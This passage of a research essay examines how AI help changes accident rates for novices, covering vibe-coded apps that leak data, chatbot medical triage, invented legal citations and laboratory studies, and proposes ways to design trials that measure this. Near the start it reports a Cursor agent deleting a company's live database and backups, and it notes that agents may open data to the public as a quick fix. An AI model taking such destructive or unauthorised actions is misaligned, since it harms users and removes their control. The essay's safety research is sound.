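Deletions are usually obvious at once, unlike data leaks, which can go unnoticed for months. Replit's agent deleted a customer's database in 2025, and a similar accident happened to a company called PocketOS in spring 2026. According to Security Boulevard's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Exposing Corporate, Personal Data*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's entire live database and the backups stored on the same system. The deletion took nine seconds and a single command to PocketOS's hosting provider.

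Even a database expert can't be expected to catch an error in nine seconds. Lowering $m$ in such cases requires the system to stop the command or make it reversible, for example by giving the agent only a copy of the data, requiring a person to approve deletions, or keeping backups where the agent can't reach them. These protections would help both experts and novices, but experts are more likely to set them up beforehand, so novices depend more on the platform to provide them.

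### Secure defaults

A secure default is a setting that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it. According to Axios, some vibe-coding tools instead made new apps public unless the user switched them to private. People who cannot program are the least likely to look for that setting, even though they need it most.

The platforms place much of the responsibility on their users. The public record of a security flaw in Lovable, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), describes missing database rules that let strangers read or change data on sites built with Lovable before mid-April 2025. Lovable disputes the record because each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. That may make customers legally responsible, but it doesn't teach them how to protect the data. Dor Zvi of RedAccess told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around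 security."

PPC Land reports that for years companies left files open to the public on Amazon's cloud storage service, and that many security experts partly blamed the service's confusing settings. Those companies often had technical staff, so if they made this mistake in large numbers, people who can't program will too.

Since October 30, 2026, Supabase no longer makes new tables available through its public interface by default, according to Abbi Labs. Existing tables keep their old access, so the change doesn't protect apps like those in the scans. Researchers could compare how often apps created shortly before and after the change expose data.

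Defaults offer limited protection because agents can undo them. If a new table is closed, an app that needs it will show an error, and the agent's quickest repair may be to open the table to everyone. Many of the flaws in the audit arose this way. The default will work better if the platform makes the safe repair just as easy, or tests the app as a stranger would before publishing it. A private default is also less convenient for people who want a public website, but it requires only one extra click from them.

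### What the data can fill in

Platform figures give rough estimates of two terms in the formula for expected harm, the number of builders and the number of apps each one makes. Scans of live apps estimate only the product of the next two terms, $e \times m$, because an app that exposes data contains an error that nobody has yet caught. To separate the two, researchers would have to watch people build apps and record which of the agent's errors they catch before publishing. The average harm per uncaught error, $h$, is almost unknown. Moltbook exposed a great deal of data with no reported loss, while PocketOS lost a whole database at once.

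Lovable's users may put about four million apps online a year, a rough estimate based on the company's published growth figures. If 0.5% to 4.7% of them expose private data, that is 20,000 to 190,000 apps a year. This ninefold range comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as exposure. Researchers could settle that with fairly little effort by contacting the owners of a random sample of apps.

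These figures don't yet measure accident uplift because they lack a baseline. Suppose that without AI, paid developers would have built two million of these apps, 1% of those would have exposed data, and nobody would have built the rest. The baseline would then be 20,000 exposed apps. Accident uplift would be zero at the low end of the range and about 170,000 apps a year at the high end.

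## Accidents in health, law and laboratories

Most accidents are harder to find than data leaks in public apps. A person who follows bad medical advice may get worse without telling a doctor that a chatbot was involved. Laboratory studies have recorded whether novices succeeded, but not how often they had accidents. Mistakes in court cases are easier to find because the other side has a strong reason to look for them.

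### Deciding what to do about symptoms

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots help people respond sensibly to symptoms. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the best action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

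The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the web or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the best action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
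| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the AI users. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the best action, which was 43% of the time overall, compared with 20% for random guessing. Choosing the right action probably matters more for safety than naming the condition, since someone who goes to hospital with the wrong illness in mind will still see a doctor. By that measure, accident uplift was close to zero compared with a web search. With or without AI, people tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, though no one was harmed because the participants were not actually ill.

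When talking with users, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, far less often than when they received the whole scenario at once. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later.

People were also poor at picking out the good suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were relevant, only slightly better than if they had picked suggestions at random. One participant trusted the answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

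The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words. A chatbot advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a "preformulation gap" between a patient's vague or misleading account and a description that a clinician could use. Written test cases usually don't include this gap, because a doctor has already chosen which facts to include. A model can therefore do very well on them and still be little help to someone who doesn't know to mention a stiff neck.

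### Newer models

The three models in the study are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit. Most published tests of newer models don't involve users, so they can't show whether users would benefit.

They also disagree about the models themselves. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) examines a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers varied 60 written cases to get 960 responses, and the service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. For example, for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended a check within 24 to 48 hours. It did recognise classic emergencies such as strokes, but people are also most likely to recognise those without help.

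*Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* (Brown, 2025) reports much better results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both identified all five simulated emergencies, while the British health service's online symptom checker missed one. However, a model that missed a quarter of all emergencies would still have about a 24% chance of identifying all five. The chatbots also recommended emergency assessment for a kidney infection that didn't need it. Such excess caution is safer for the patient but makes other patients wait longer.

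According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians at one hospital watched all 98 conversations and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Zero stops in 98 conversations is still compatible with a true stop rate of about 3%, and the study had no comparison group.

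More direct evidence could come from Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial of 6,360 people that finished in July 2025. It also uses invented cases. According to the trial directory Veeva, it compares people using the chatbot DeepSeek with people using a search engine, and compares both groups' final answers with their first guesses. The changes could show how often the AI corrects a mistake and how often it leads someone to abandon a correct decision.

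### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in a medical journal in August 2025, describes a real accident. A 60-year-old man arrived at an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he had replaced his salt with sodium bromide he bought online.

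He did this for three months. In hospital he began to hallucinate and tried to escape, and the doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold. His blood bromide level was about 230 times the upper limit of the normal range. He left after three weeks and was stable at a check-up two weeks later.

The doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He recalled reading that bromide could replace chloride, though the report notes that this was probably for other uses, such as cleaning. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man's accident may therefore have followed from an answer that was true in another setting. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms of service.

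A single case can prove that an accident is possible and suggest how it happens, but it can't show how often such accidents happen, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm.

The baseline is uncertain even for this one man. He had studied nutrition at college, distilled his own water and ate such a restricted diet that he lacked several vitamins. He might have found bromide without AI, since bromide in supplements and sedatives has poisoned other people. But a web search might equally have led him to a page about bromide poisoning, and a doctor would almost certainly have stopped him.

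### An AI check on trained clinicians

In Kenya, AI seems to have reduced clinical errors. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that reviews clinicians' notes during a visit. OpenAI, which worked with Penda on the research, describes it as a safety net that activates only when there may be an error. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that, across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper estimates that the tool could prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda alone. These results depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool.

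A later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured what happened to the patients. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often provide care where doctors are scarce. Those in the trial treated 9,691 patients, and the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

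Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed, probably because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group. The adjusted estimate is more trustworthy, but it is compatible with no effect.

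The clinicians' written work improved more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI. This is consistent with the uncertain result for patients, because many patients get better despite a mistake. If AI prevented 16% of treatment failures, that would be about 15 of the 94 in the control group, too few for a trial of this size to detect reliably. A fall in errors is therefore much easier to show than a fall in accidents.

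There was no sign that the tool hurt anyone. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. Experts examined 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and rated 4.2% of the advice as somewhat or clearly unsafe.

A bigger problem was that clinicians often didn't follow good advice. They followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's choice unjustified in 71.6% of cases, although they had rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. In other experiments, clinicians followed wrong advice too readily, but at Penda the tool could probably have prevented more errors if the clinicians there had trusted it more.

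Michigan Public (2026) reports one case in which AI may have prevented harm, unlike in the bromide poisoning. A clinical officer named Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her notice signs of a heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. This case can't provide a rate either, and a database of AI accidents would not include a baby who got the right treatment.

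The Penda results don't carry over easily to people at home. A clinical officer examines the patient and writes down the relevant findings, while the people in Bean and colleagues' study had to work out which symptoms to mention. Penda's clinicians also made their own assessment for the AI to check, whereas many chatbot users have no plan of their own.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers cite earlier decisions to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, includes court and tribunal decisions which find or imply that someone relied on false material from AI, usually invented citations. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed.

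The list had reached 2,184 decisions by October 10, 2026, according to the legal technology company Vaquill. Of these, 1,492 came from the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the American decisions, or 59%, and 587 involved lawyers. Vaquill doesn't give the worldwide share for people without a lawyer.

The 59% doesn't show that untrained people are more likely to make this mistake, because we don't know how many AI-assisted documents each group filed. But 587 entries do show that training doesn't reliably prevent it. Lawyers know how to look up a case but may not bother, while people without a lawyer may not know where to look or that they need to. The output of tools made for legal research still needs checking. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

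Charlotin's list grew quickly during 2025, but the pace has since levelled off. Combining his figures with those from Vaquill and from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) gives these rates:

| Period | Decisions added | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to December 16, 2025 | 541 | 2.8 |
| December 16, 2025 to May 17, 2026 | 765 | 5.0 |
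| May 17 to October 10, 2026 | 729 | 5.0 |

If AI use in court kept growing over the past year, the steady rate could mean that each AI-assisted filing has become less likely to contain an invented case. It could also mean that Charlotin can process only about five decisions a day, or that judges no longer comment on every false citation.

Each entry is one decision, which can cover several invented cases. Law360 Canada separately counted at least 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 2026.

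### Why courts catch these errors

A legal citation is unusually easy to check because it names a particular court decision that should be in a public record. A failed search is therefore strong evidence that the citation was made up. Medical advice rarely contains anything that an outsider could check so quickly.

Courts also have people whose job is to check for errors. The opposing side benefits from finding them, and the judge has to read the arguments before ruling. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, but the two lawyers still missed the error and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

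Judges then describe the user's mistake with AI in a written decision that is public and dated. Few other fields produce such a record.

Even so, the list leaves out errors that nobody challenged, and Vaquill notes that their number is unknown. A dispute may settle before anyone checks the citations, or neither side may have a lawyer. A distorted summary of a real case is also harder to catch than an invented case. The most harmful error would be an invented case that persuades a judge, and it would stay off the list until someone discovered it. Many of the listed errors are better described as near misses for the other side, since somebody caught them before they affected the ruling.

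Getting caught can itself harm the person who made the error, though. Among the list's American entries that involve lawyers and give a dollar figure, the median payment was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000. In an early case in Maine, the court dismissed the complaint of a person representing themselves and ordered them to pay the other side's legal costs. The opponent also has to pay someone to search for decisions that don't exist. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a New York judge's warning that false citations can damage the reputations of the judges named in them.

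It is harder to say how many of these people AI left worse off. In 2023, an Australian court found that a man representing himself had cited authorities that didn't exist, possibly with help from a chatbot. It also found no merit in the rest of his appeal, so he would probably have lost anyway. AFP quotes Charlotin as saying that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right about the underlying dispute.

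Others might have given up a good claim without AI. Riana Pfefferkorn, who analysed the list for Stanford, considers it unsurprising that people who can't afford a lawyer turn to cheap AI tools, but a "scandal" that the tools have damaged so many of their cases (quoted in Willison, 2025). Charlotin, in Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, argues that AI has nevertheless improved access to justice. Both could be right. To weigh the two effects, researchers would have to compare how similar people fared when they represented themselves with and without AI, including those whose documents contained no errors.

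### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, in which ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1 model. Four of the five people with o1 and three of the five without it completed the task within the two attempts allowed.

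With groups this small, a difference of one person means very little, and experts also helped participants who got stuck. But the detailed results show how errors could go unnoticed. One person in each group completed every step, yet the final test failed to confirm the protein. Outside an experiment, these participants might have assumed that their work had succeeded.

The researchers monitored participants for safety but published no count of accidents or unsafe actions. They had also chosen a task in which no likely mistake could create a hazard. This was the right choice for volunteers, but it meant the pilot could hardly have measured accident uplift through injuries. The paper recommends that future studies record the number and type of mistakes, such as using a material inappropriately. That would provide some evidence about accident risk without endangering anyone.

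During preparations for the study, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. That mistake only causes confusion, but it could be dangerous on another machine, where a red button might exist and do something else. The o1 model seemed to fix this problem, though its long answers slowed people down.

The paper suggests that AI systems could refuse to give specific instructions for common laboratory equipment. That might hinder an attacker, but it could make accidents more likely if a well-meaning novice then guessed how the equipment works. Safeguards against misuse therefore need to be tested separately for their effect on accidents.

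### Amateur biologists and outbreaks

Neither this pilot nor the much larger Active Site trial is a good guide to amateurs working at home. Participants in both studies had training beforehand, worked under supervision and used materials that someone else had selected. An amateur at home may have none of these safeguards, and no employer who has to record an injury.

Good data on accidents among amateur biologists are scarce, so even the baseline accident rate is hard to estimate. Most hobby projects probably use harmless organisms, so a mistake would usually ruin only the experiment. AI could make these projects safer by explaining how to handle waste or when to use a supervised laboratory. The greater concern is that someone will move on to more dangerous organisms because AI has made the work seem manageable. Data on beginners' typical projects would be of little use in estimating that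 risk.

Researchers can't wait for enough outbreaks to measure the risk directly, so they may have to rely on forecasts. A forecast of "human-caused" outbreaks could cover accidental escapes, deliberate releases or both. Suppose experts predict that better AI help for novices would raise the yearly chance of such an outbreak from 0.2% to 0.6%. Accident uplift is zero if the whole increase comes from deliberate releases, but 0.2 percentage points a year if half comes from accidental escapes. Forecasters would need to estimate the two causes separately, and also how many escapes AI might prevent.

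Such estimates deserve some caution, because forecasters and specialists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed in the Active Site trial. Predicting the result of an experiment that would finish within months should be easier than predicting a rare disaster.

### Visible, reversible and widespread harm

The number of known accidents in a field depends heavily on how easily other people can see them. Courts have issued more than 2,000 decisions about AI errors, while the bromide poisoning is a single published case. This difference doesn't mean that AI's legal advice is more dangerous than its medical advice.

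| | Who is likely to notice | Can the harm be undone? | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Sometimes nobody, because illness has many causes | Sometimes | Mostly the user or someone in their care |
| Law | The opponent or the judge | Often, at a cost | The user, the opponent and the court |
| Laboratories | People nearby for a spill, possibly nobody for an infection | Usually for a spill, not for an outbreak | Mostly the worker, but in rare cases the public |

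Medical accidents can be hard to detect even in a hospital. The man with bromide poisoning didn't at first mention taking anything, and the standard blood test counted the bromide as chloride. Less persistent doctors might have recorded a psychotic episode and never learned that ChatGPT was involved. He recovered, but someone with a brain bleed who stays at home may not.

A medical accident usually affects one person, but a great many people are exposed to the risk. Bean and colleagues cite a survey in which one in six American adults consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. That is more than 40 million people. If one in a million of them came to serious harm each month, there would be about 500 accidents a year, and a collection of published case reports would miss nearly all of them.

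Legal errors are easier to correct because court procedure allows replies and appeals. But an appeal costs money, and someone who misses a deadline may permanently lose a valid claim. The harm seldom spreads far beyond the parties and the court, unless another judge relies on the mistaken ruling.

Most mistakes by novices in laboratories waste materials or hurt one person at most, but an escaped pathogen could infect people with no connection to the laboratory. A hundred supervised sessions without a serious accident would provide some reassurance about spills, but almost no information about the risk of a one-in-a-million escape.

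## Experiments that could measure accident uplift

Random assignment would supply the baseline that case reports and app scans lack. A trial could give AI to a random half of a group of novices, let everyone attempt a risky job and count the accidents. For most jobs, though, accidents are too rare for an affordable trial to record enough of them.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose nobody has an accident in $n$ attempts. The true risk could still be above zero. The highest plausible risk $p$ is the one at which such a lucky run would happen only 5% of the time:

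$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is known as the rule of three, and it works for samples larger than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no reported complications. Even if Active Site had logged accidents and found none among its 77 AI users, the true share of such users who have an accident in eight weeks could have been almost 4%.

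A count of zero also means little if nobody looked carefully. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers searched for harm, how many people they studied and for how long.

Measuring accident uplift is harder still, because it requires a comparison between two groups. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. If the risk is $p_0$ without AI and $p_1$ with it, each group needs about this many people:

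$$n \approx 7.85 \times \frac{p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

A trial needs about 2,300 people per group to detect a rise in accident risk from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 per group to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Trials of the same sizes could detect AI halving the risk, from 2% to 1% or from 0.2% to 0.1%. Rarer accidents require larger trials because, in each case, the two groups together need to have about 70 accidents.

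Active Site's trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per person. At that rate, the smaller of these trials would cost about $57 million and the larger about $580 million. Those estimates are too high because most of the costs of such a trial are fixed, as Righetti points out in the METR essay. But if 1% of participants would normally have an accident, a trial of Active Site's size could reliably detect an increase only if the rate rose to at least roughly 12%.

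*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes from its pilot that uplift studies should aim for detailed description instead of statistical power. Description is a good way to discover which mistakes matter, and a larger trial should probably start with it. But a description of ten people can't show whether AI causes more accidents than it prevents.

### Seeded hazards

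A seeded hazard is a danger that researchers deliberately place in a task, in a safe form, to see whether participants notice it. In a wiring task, it could be a wrongly labelled switch on a low-voltage practice board. A real accident usually requires a hazard, a person who misses it and some bad luck. With a seeded hazard, researchers don't have to wait for the hazard or the bad luck, so they can learn from every participant.

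If novices miss a seeded hazard 30% of the time without AI and 45% of the time with it, about 160 people per group are enough to detect the difference. Planting several hazards for each person reduces that number, though not in proportion, because someone who notices one is more likely to notice the others. If the correlation between one person's results is 0.2, six hazards give about as much information as three independent ones, so about 54 people per group would be enough.

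Some researchers want stricter standards than these. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, to avoid missing a danger. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims, which guards against false alarms. With accident uplift, both errors could hurt people, since a false alarm might lead a company to withdraw a tool that prevents accidents. A trial with one hazard per person could meet both standards with about 400 people per group.

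The test should also be two-sided, so that it can detect an effect in either direction. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test because they asked only whether AI improved performance.

Seeded hazards show how often participants miss a danger that is already there, but not how often they create one. If researchers counted only the flaws they had planted, they would miss the benefit of an AI that writes safe code from the start. A trial therefore also has to count the dangers that participants introduce.

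The choice of hazards can decide the result, because an AI may easily find a flaw in code but have no way of noticing a burning smell. Researchers could reduce this problem by drawing hazards from records of real accidents and publishing their selection rule in advance. They should also plant only a few, because people who find several in a short time will start looking for more. Harmless decoys would show whether participants can recognise danger or just flag everything.

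### Near misses, expert scores and simulations

Near misses are more common than accidents, so a trial that counts them needs fewer people. If there are ten near misses for every accident, a rise in accidents from 1% to 2% would come with a rise in near misses from 10% to 20%. A trial could detect that increase in near misses with about 200 people per group.

However, AI may change the number of near misses per accident. An AI that stops people at the last moment turns accidents into near misses, so near misses become more common as people become safer. Researchers should therefore record whether luck or a correction prevented the harm. They also need observers or automatic logs, because novices can't report a near miss they didn't notice.

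For tasks too dangerous to carry out, participants can write down what they would do next, and experts can rate how harmful it would be. Wu and colleagues scored physicians' treatment plans this way. But experts disagree. In *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, 30 reviewers judged whether clinical cases involved an adverse event. By the study's estimates, the least sensitive reviewer recognised 6% of the true events and the most sensitive 93%. The average reviewer recognised about 64% and correctly judged that about 83% of the other cases did not involve one.

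Reviewers' errors make a real difference between the groups look smaller. If the true rates of dangerous plans were 30% and 45%, an average reviewer would report about 31% and 38%. The trial would then need about 710 people per group instead of 160. Using the majority view of three reviewers would reduce this to about 380, provided they don't all make the same mistakes.

Simulations allow accidents to happen without hurting anyone. Researchers can try to steal invented customer data from a practice app, and a practice fuse box can light a lamp whenever the user would have received a shock. But people may take more risks when they have nothing to lose. Researchers could pay a bonus for finished work and deduct money for each simulated accident. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that incentives may dramatically affect participants' performance, so it would be worth testing whether a larger deduction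 changes the result.

### When a substitute outcome misleads

Seeded hazards and near misses are what medical researchers call surrogate outcomes, which are measured in place of the outcome people care about. Surrogates can fail, as one did in a well-known medical case.

After a heart attack, some people have frequent extra heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed these beats, so doctors had good reason to expect them to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomly assigned 1,498 patients to one of the drugs or a placebo, after checking that the drugs suppressed their extra beats. Journal Watch (1991) reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs improved the surrogate measure, extra heartbeats, but more than doubled the death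 rate. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should stop using treatments designed solely to suppress these beats.

A trial that measures only the share of hazards people miss could mislead researchers in a similar way. Suppose an AI reduces that share by a third but also makes people confident enough to attempt twice as many jobs. If nothing else changes, accidents rise by a third, but the researchers would conclude that the AI had made people safer.

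*Cardiac magnetic resonance imaging parameters as surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* lists three kinds of evidence that support a surrogate, taken from international guidelines for drug trials. For missed hazards they would be:

- a plausible reason why missing hazards leads to accidents
- data showing that people who miss more hazards have more accidents
- trials showing that when a tool changes how many hazards people miss, accidents change to match

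The extra heartbeats met the first two requirements and failed the last. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes this as common, with candidate surrogates usually holding up when researchers compare patients but less often when they compare treatments. One reason is that a treatment can affect the final outcome without acting through the surrogate. AI can do the same by leading people to attempt more.

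Standards for surrogate outcomes can be too strict, though. *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* (Buyse, 2011) suggests that the first formal definition of a surrogate, by the statistician Ross Prentice, may have made researchers too pessimistic about finding any that qualify. An imperfect surrogate is still useful for deciding which tools deserve a larger trial.

Software is probably the best place to test whether missed hazards predict accidents, because researchers can also count the apps that expose data. They would need to try several AI tools and safeguards and check whether those that reduce missed hazards also reduce the number of apps that expose data. Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar check for safe substitutes in misuse studies, but their minimum standard is unclear because they ask for an $R^2$ above 0.25 in one place and a correlation of at least 0.25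 in another. The second is much weaker, since a substitute with a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variation in the real outcome.

A surrogate that predicts accidents when people build apps may not predict them when people do electrical wiring, so each new kind of task needs its own evidence. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors wrongly extended the heart trial's results to patients with quite different conditions.

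### A trial with a school-trip app

Building a small app that stores personal data would be a good task for a first trial. It is harmless if the data are invented, and people without programming skills already build such apps. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a Romanian primary-school teacher with no programming job who used AI to make one for managing school trips. She wrote a specification, had the AI build the app, tested it and got its bugs fixed. She was better prepared than many users, because she had taken an AI course and made more than 20 other things with Google's AI.

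In the trial, researchers would ask adults who can't program to organise an imaginary school trip. They would receive invented records of 60 children, including allergies and parents' phone numbers, and have a week to arrange for parents to check and update them. The trial would have four groups:

| Group | Tools | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Novices without AI | Web search, spreadsheets, form builders and templates | The baseline |
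| Novices with AI | The same, plus a current coding agent | Accident uplift |
| Novices with AI and a safety check | The same agent, plus an automatic test before publication | How much a safeguard helps |
| Professional developers | Whatever they normally use | The risk of hiring someone |

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* made a similar comparison between experts, novices without AI and novices with AI on some of its tests. It also tested AI models alone. The app trial could easily do the same by giving the agent a standard request many times.

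Every participant would face the same planted hazards. The starter database could be open to the public, and its records could include medical details that the class trip doesn't require. Someone claiming to be a parent could send a message asking for the whole class list. The AI can find the open database by itself, but the user may be the only one able to question whether the message is really from a parent.

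Researchers would record six things:

- **Success:** whether parents can find and update their own child's record.
- **Confidence:** how likely participants think it is that a stranger could read the data, both before and after building the app. These answers also provide a calibration score.
- **Hazards noticed:** which seeded hazards and decoys participants flag or fix.
- **Requests for help:** whether they pay part of their fee to consult a professional, and whether they needed to.
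- **Decision to release:** whether they publish the app, hold it back or give up.
- **Exposed data:** whether a tester acting as a stranger can read a child's record.

The main outcome would be the share of people in each group who publish something that exposes a child's record. Measuring the share who publish any security flaw would leave little room for an increase, because Deng and colleagues found at least one in 91% of live apps. Researchers should also report actual counts. *The Vibe Shift in Software Engineering* (2026) reports 22% more vulnerabilities with vibe coding than with traditional coding. Its results table describes the traditional level only as "minimal detected", so readers can't tell from the table how many more vulnerabilities there were.

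An automated attack would measure the main outcome more fairly than a human reviewer, who might recognise AI-written code and judge it differently. Human reviewers would still be useful for identifying which dangers participants had introduced themselves.

Keeping the baseline group from using AI would take some effort. Search engines now include AI answers, and participants may have a chatbot on their phones. Active Site blocked AI tools on the laptops and the network, but four of the 76 people in its internet group still reported occasional use. The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggest an "amnesty" at the end, when people can admit to using AI without losing pay. The problem would be worse in a week-long trial at home, so supervised sessions may be worth paying for.

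### Letting people decline

In most experiments, everyone attempts the task, so the results leave out any accidents that happen because AI leads more people to try. In this trial, participants could build an app, pay a professional from a budget they would otherwise keep, or use something simpler, such as a shared spreadsheet.

Invented results for 350 people per group show why this matters:

| | Without AI | With AI |
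|---|---|---|
| Try to build an app | 70 | 245 |
| Publish it | 35 | 210 |
| Publish an app that exposes data | 14 | 42 |
| Exposed apps per attempt | 20% | 17% |
| Exposed apps per person invited | 4% | 12% |

AI triples the number of exposed apps when people can decline to build one. If researchers had made everyone build an app, and the risk per attempt had stayed the same, they would have found slightly fewer exposed apps with AI than without it.

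But people who decline still have to handle the children's records somehow. If 20% of these people expose the data in another way, perhaps through a spreadsheet that anyone can open, the total is 70 exposures without AI and 63 with it, so AI prevents accidents overall. Researchers therefore have to follow everyone they invited, including those who never open the coding tool.

Comparing only the people who attempted an app would also undo the random assignment. The AI group would include many people who would have declined without AI, and these people may be less skilled or less cautious. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes how a similar comparison went wrong in a trial of the heart drug lorcainide. By the sixth week, nine of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with one of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients still available for testing, severe rhythm problems affected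 two of 24 on the drug and 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was effective against rhythm problems, but the comparison left out the patients who had died.

To measure the risk per attempt fairly, as well as people's choice to make an attempt, researchers could add a compulsory second stage. They would randomly select some of those who decline and pay them to build the app anyway. In Active Site's trial, participants could choose which laboratory tasks to work on, and Hong and colleagues note that this made the effect of AI on each task harder to isolate.

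Groups of 350 would give about 98% power to detect the difference between 4% and 12%, and about 80% power to detect a safety check that halves exposures from 12% to 6%. The professional group could be smaller, but the estimate of its exposure rate would be rough. If 60 professionals exposed no data, their true rate could still be 5%.

### Danger to participants

Unlike an imaginary school trip, experiments with electricity, medicines or microbes could physically hurt someone, so researchers would have to remove the danger but keep the decision they want to observe. Active Site did this by using a harmless strain of bacteria, a virus that doesn't cause disease, and human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens. An independent ethics board approved the trial.

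Safety training protects participants but can distort the result. A novice at home has usually had none, so a trial that teaches everyone to handle waste may miss the accidents that ignorance of waste handling would cause. It is safer to train participants fully for any real danger left in the experiment and test their judgment on harmless imitations of hazards that the training doesn't cover.

A supervisor must also step in if someone is about to get hurt. Researchers can count each intervention as a near miss, as long as the supervisor follows the same written rule for both groups. They should also set a limit on real injuries in advance. *Efficacy and safety of venous angioplasty of the extracranial veins*, the plan for a trial in multiple sclerosis, calls for a review if serious adverse events reach two among the first 27 patients or five among the first 79. Either count would mean at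 least a 90% probability that the true rate exceeds 4%. A wiring trial would need a much lower limit, since its participants get no medical benefit.

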